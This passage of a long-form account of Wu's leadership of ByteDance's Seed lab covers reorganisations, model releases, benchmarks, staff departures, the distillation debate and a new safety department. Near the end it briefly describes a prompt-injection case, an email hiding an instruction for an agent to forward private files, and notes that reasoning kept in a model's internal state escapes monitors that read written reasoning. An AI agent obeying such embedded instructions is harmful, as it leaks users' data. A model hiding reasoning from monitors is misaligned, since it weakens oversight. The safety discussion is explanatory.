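He did change how the researchers worked together. According to LatePost's reporting, as summarised by 雷峰网, Wu spoke individually with more than 100 core researchers after he arrived and concluded that Seed had many talented people but that its groups cooperated poorly. ByteDance had long let separate teams try competing approaches and then backed the ones that worked. This suits early research, when nobody knows which idea will succeed, but is a poor fit for training one very large model, because the data, algorithms and computing systems come from different teams and a fault in any of them can delay the rest.

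During 2025 Seed divided its research into three levels:

| Level | Work |
| --- | --- |
| Edge | Long-term exploration |
| Focus | Development of the next generation of models |
| Base | Training and delivery of current models |

Wu also pushed teams to share their data and code. Some teams that had held progress meetings only once every three months moved to monthly reports, and some core teams began to meet about every two weeks. Long-term projects stayed free from regular targets, while the teams building the main models faced more frequent checks. This division is sensible, but it leaves open how a promising idea moves from Edge into a model that ByteDance has to deliver.

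In the second half of 2025, training of the next Doubao model became unstable as the model grew, and several teams spent about three months changing its design and data before it could launch in early 2026. Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left ByteDance in June 2026, told LatePost's podcast that some technical proposals had been available for months, but the teams discussed and tested alternatives at length before choosing the original proposals. His account suggests that Seed still made decisions slowly, even with more frequent meetings.

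The division of power between Wu and Zhu ended the same year, when Zhu stopped reporting to Liang and began reporting to Wu. Most accounts, including 雷峰网's, date the change to October 2025, but 字母榜 puts it in the middle of the year and says that it made Wu the undisputed head of Seed. Zhu stayed at the laboratory, and in the reorganisation of August 2026 he took charge of post-training for conversational products such as Doubao.

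## Leading Seed in 2026: models, reorganisation and safety

The training problems of late 2025 took several teams about three months to fix and delayed Seed 2.0. ByteDance released the model in mid-February 2026, just before the Spring Festival holiday. According to 字母榜, it reached eighth place on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. No other Chinese model made the top ten.

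*字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, 2026) calls Seed 2.0 the key model of Wu's time in charge. The model won praise inside ByteDance for coping with the holiday rush, but the market responded coolly. Programmers and businesses had begun paying for models that write software, an area where the Chinese start-ups Zhipu (with GLM-5) and Moonshot (with Kimi K2.5) were clearly ahead.

### The 200-billion-parameter video model

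Press accounts trace only one decision about a particular model to Wu, on the size of a video generator. Late in 2025, the team behind Seedance, Seed's series of video generators, discussed over dinner how large to make its next model. Zeng Yan, who led its pretraining, wanted at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues worried about the cost and the risk of failure, and preferred to train a model with 100 billion first. 雷峰网, citing the business outlet 36Kr, reports that the question went to a formal review, where Wu and Zhou Chang, the head of visual and multimodal generation, backed Zeng.

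Video generators of this kind work by diffusion. The system compresses each training clip into a much smaller set of numbers, adds random noise, and trains a network to remove it. To generate a new clip, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. If every step uses the whole network, doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation needed to train on a given amount of video and to make each clip. Testing the design with a 100-billion-parameter model would have taken less computation.

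Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026 and drew wide attention. It generates picture and sound together in one network, which helps them match, according to 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*. 雷峰网 goes straight from the review to this release, but neither account gives the model's size. Two or three months is a short time to train and launch such a large model, so the decision may have concerned a later version. Zeng proposed the riskier option, and Wu's contribution was to approve it when a safer one was available.

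### The August reorganisation

Until the summer of 2026, Seed mostly organised its teams by type of data or ability, such as text, code, vision and reasoning, and many teams had their own data-preparation and post-training staff. 钛媒体 explains that this arrangement helped Seed fill gaps quickly. But the teams increasingly duplicated each other's work, and even ByteDance no longer had enough computing power for so many parallel projects.

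In August, the foundation-model team created four departments. All four heads report directly to Wu. The internal announcement gave the purpose as merging similar work and reducing overlap. 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组* (2026) lists the heads and their duties:

| Department | Head | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Data for all types of model input, from text and code to images and speech |
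| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Reinforcement learning to raise models' general reasoning ability |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Agents and models for office and business use |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Conversational models for consumer products |

The change went further than the data sharing Wu had pushed for in 2025. ByteDance wants its next generation of models to handle language, code, images and speech in a single network. Someone then has to decide how much of each kind of data to train on and at what stage, which is difficult when every team prepares its own. The drawback is that Seed can try fewer ideas at once, so a wrong choice by its leaders does more damage.

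The reorganisation also fits a plan for a much larger model. 陈 and 高 reported on 6 August that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. Xiang Liang would lead the work with Shen Ke, who is responsible for pretraining data. The aim was to overtake rivals with a larger model rather than match their size, and a person close to Seed compared the plan to a gamble. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) stresses that the plan was at an early stage. According to 钛媒体, foreign media were reporting by November that Seed had begun pretraining a model with up to 10 trillion parameters.

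Such a model needs far more data; otherwise the extra parameters mostly relearn the same material. In a speech reproduced in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026), Zhu cited industry estimates that the leading American laboratories pretrain their models on close to 200 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). He thought at least half of this data was synthetic, meaning written by other models. Producing 100 trillion usable tokens might require generating 1,000 trillion and discarding the rest.

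Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one with a network of the same size. Generating 1,000 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly as much computation as training on 333 trillion, more than the whole 200-trillion-token training run. Smaller generating models would reduce this, but the scale still helps explain why Wu's new structure has a department for pretraining data alone.

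### Seed 2.1 and its rivals

ByteDance released Seed 2.1 on 23 June 2026. 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, reports ByteDance's claim that the Pro version had the top score on GDPval, which tests models on real work tasks. ByteDance also placed the Pro version in the leading group on Agents' Last Exam, a new test of difficult professional tasks, and argued that developers had had little time to tune their models for the test.

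Outside testers found a weaker model. 字母榜 gathered these results in August:

| Test | Seed 2.1 or Doubao | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index of general ability | Not near the top | Kimi K3 57.1; DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2 above 50 |
| SWE-Multilingual (software engineering) | 67.00 | Claude Fable 5: 88.85 |
| OSCHINA, logic and mathematics | 8.2 | DeepSeek 9.7, Claude 9.8 |
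| OSCHINA, software engineering | 7.8 | Last of six models |
| OSCHINA, correcting factual errors | 8.0 | Last of six |
| OSCHINA, understanding Chinese | 9.8 | First of six |

The commentary column 字母榜 used these figures to argue that Wu's job might be at risk. It gives no margins of error for the scores from OSCHINA, a Chinese open-source software community. The SWE-Multilingual comparison is with an American model, so it does not show how far Seed trails its Chinese rivals. Testers at another community, 晓天衡宇, gave Seed 2.1 Pro 53.52 for agent tasks, but the score is hard to interpret without a rival's for comparison. They also asked the model to build a Super Mario game, and the hero in the result could not jump.

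Even so, the overall criticism looks right. LatePost's reporters used their own sources and reached a similar conclusion about coding. ByteDance now concedes much of the criticism: Zhu said in December that the company was not among the front-runners and was still fairly far behind the leading laboratories.

Seed has not had a new flagship language model since. 钛媒体's *独家｜字节豆包2.2推迟发布，Coding疯狂补课* reported on 31 August that ByteDance had postponed Doubao 2.2, planned for that month, while Moonshot and Zhipu kept releasing new models. ByteDance upgraded 2.1 Pro in September, but 2.2 had still not appeared by early December, according to 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*. By then, Seed's newest main language model was more than five months old.

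Wu did not cause all of this. Zhu said that the leading laboratories had already bet on having models think longer when answering in the second half of 2024, before Wu arrived. But he also said that AI coding then improved faster than ByteDance expected, and most of that improvement happened while Wu was running model development. A lack of money is also a weak excuse, since 凤凰网 cites a Bloomberg report from May that ByteDance was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

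### Departures

More than 70 people left Seed in the year or so to April 2026, 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent, according to DoNews's *字节Seed* news page. 雷峰网 puts Seed's staff at about 1,000 and 字母榜 at about 2,000, so the loss was roughly 3.5% to 7%. That is modest for a field in which rivals bid heavily for researchers.

The seniority of those leaving is a bigger concern. Seven core researchers left in 2025, some for Meta and Apple. Gu Quanquan, who left in June 2026, had built the team that worked on optimising and scaling pretraining for Seed 2.0, and had also led research on protein models, according to 钛媒体's *顾全全离开字节Seed，豆包收费是一条暗线* (2026). Huang Wenhao, the head of model evaluation, left in October, reportedly to start a company.

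Zhou Chang's case bears most directly on Wu's management. In June, Zhou also took over Seed's robotics team. Two months later, the reorganisation merged his original group, which worked on models that understand images, into the language-model organisation. An insider told 钛媒体 that Zhou had lost his home territory. 钛媒体 reports that he has since left, but 雷峰网 found conflicting accounts and no firm link between the reorganisation and his plans. If he did leave because of the reorganisation, Wu's attempt to remove overlap lost him the executive who had sided with him on the larger video model.

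Seed's recruits include Guo Daya, the first author of DeepSeek's R1 paper, whom ByteDance hired to strengthen mathematical reasoning and agents.

### Video, speech and the refusal to distil

Seed's video models are the main evidence in Wu's favour. 字母榜 reports that Seedance led Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking in August with 1,225 points, ahead of Google's Veo, but does not give Veo's score. Seedance 2.5, released at the end of July, doubled the maximum length of a single shot to 30 seconds and accepts up to 50 reference files. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) suggests another version is close.

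The lead also brings in money. People close to ByteDance's cloud business told 陈 and 高 that Seedance and the image-generation model Seedream accounted for more than half of the tokens customers used on Doubao's models.

Seed's speech work is weaker evidence of Wu's impact, because an insider already rated ByteDance's voice model highly when he arrived. Seed now works on speech for live conversation and translation, but the reports don't compare this work with that of rivals.

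DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that video was a good business but had nothing to do with the upper limit of intelligence. Zeng's team has begun to test that view. In a November paper, it applied diffusion, the method behind video generation, to text in a model called Cola2. Ordinary language models write one token after another. Cola2 compresses about two tokens on average into one point in a numerical outline, generates the outline by diffusion, and then turns it into words. Halving the sequence length halves most of the main network's computation. It also cuts the computation needed for attention to a quarter, because attention compares every position with every other.

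Cola2 averaged 60.10% on eight tests after training on about 346 billion tokens. It beat Meta's Llama-3-8B on two of them, although Llama had trained on more than 43 times as much text. That is a promising result for a small model, but Llama 3 dates from 2024 and Cola2 was still improving. The result does not yet show that Seed's lead in video will extend to its flagship language models.

ByteDance has also replied that it has accepted a slower route. In July, Wu and ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, called a meeting of all Seed staff. Zhang reportedly said that the models could lag behind the industry for a time, and he opposed distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He argued that distillation copies what Anthropic's Claude can already do, so a laboratory that relies on it can get closer to Claude but will struggle to overtake it. He also warned the team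 not to let the current enthusiasm for coding set its whole direction.

Zhu gave two further reasons in December. He expects models to do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would leave rivals with less to copy. He also said that distillation hides whether a laboratory's own research is working. For example, two pretraining recipes might produce models that score 40 and 50 on a coding test. After both train on the same trillions of tokens from a stronger model, they might score 70 and 71. The company would have a better product, but its researchers could no longer tell which recipe was better.

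This is a good argument for a laboratory with time and money, and Zhu admitted that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within months. But the argument explains Seed's lag less well. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fake accounts. According to 字母榜, MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. DeepSeek had by far the fewest but is one of the rivals that overtook Seed, while MiniMax is not. Anthropic did not accuse Zhipu. These counts cannot measure how much each company gained, but they suggest that Seed's rivals also did something else better.

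ByteDance may also have had a legal motive. People familiar with the decision told foreign media that the company was largely being cautious after its long dispute with American regulators over TikTok. But TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) points out that Zhang's reported remarks did not amount to a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Training on the outputs of Seed's own models, as the team did for Seed1.5-Thinking, does not conflict with his objection to copying a rival.

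### The safety department

In October 2026, Seed created a dedicated safety department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its head, Yan Lin, reports to Wu and was previously in charge of calibrating the Doubao model. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) says the existing Responsible AI team and some of the Chat team were to move into the new department.

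The department writes specifications for how models should behave and trains models to follow them. It also runs safety evaluations, builds protective systems and monitors risks. "Preparedness" covers dangers that grow as models become more capable, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Seed promised more open cooperation with outside researchers and independent evaluators.

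A large part of the new department's remit is keeping agents within the limits their users have authorised. For example, an email in a user's inbox might contain a hidden instruction to forward private files to a stranger. An agent asked to summarise the inbox could send the files if it had access to them, whereas a chatbot could only write a bad summary. Training can make a model less likely to obey such instructions, and strict permissions limit the harm if it still does. In guidance issued in May 2026, Chinese regulators told developers to keep agents within their authorisation and leave final decisions to users, so the department also has a regulatory purpose.

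Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, relaying the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, describes the safety department as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Its power is harder to judge because, according to 华尔街见闻's *字节Seed单设安全部门* (2026), ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in release decisions or can demand more tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, requires stronger safeguards when models reach set levels of ability. Yan reports directly to Wu, which gives the department access to Seed's head, but Wu is also under pressure to deliver an overdue model.

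Some of Seed's research could make the department's job harder. In late 2025, the laboratory developed Recycler, a design that reuses a network's internal state so that the model loses less information when it reasons in words. If more of the reasoning stays in that internal state, anyone monitoring the model through its written reasoning will see less of it.

ByteDance has a second unit with a similar name. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a separate top-level department alongside Seed, led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. It mainly supplies and checks training data.

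### Wu's public statements

Wu has said very little in public since he joined ByteDance. Press coverage of Seed in 2026 quotes no signed article, interview or recorded talk by him on AGI, reasoning or AI risk. TechNode, Yicai Global and DoNews attribute the October email to Seed or to the company, and none of them names a signatory. The email shows what a department under Wu is supposed to do, and he presumably approved it, but it is not a statement of his own views.

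Other people have spoken for the laboratory. Early in 2026, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that the company's priority for the year was to bring its models to the front of the industry. Zhang spoke at internal meetings, and his remarks reached the press second-hand. In November, The Paper reported that he said ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would catch up in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Wu and Zhang called the July meeting together, but the accounts of it include only Zhang's remarks.

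Zhu gave the fullest public statement in a speech on 3 December at the award ceremony for ByteDance's scholarships. Seed published the text the next day, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026). Zhu compared the present wave of AI to the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries, and said that ByteDance had put its money into scaling up its own models instead of investing in other general-purpose model companies. 凤凰网 called the speech the first time anyone in Seed's management had systematically explained its technical thinking in public. Wu had by then been at ByteDance for almost 22 months. The closest he has come to stating his own position on AGI is still the goal he and Zhu set at an internal meeting in March 2025, to explore the upper limit of intelligence.
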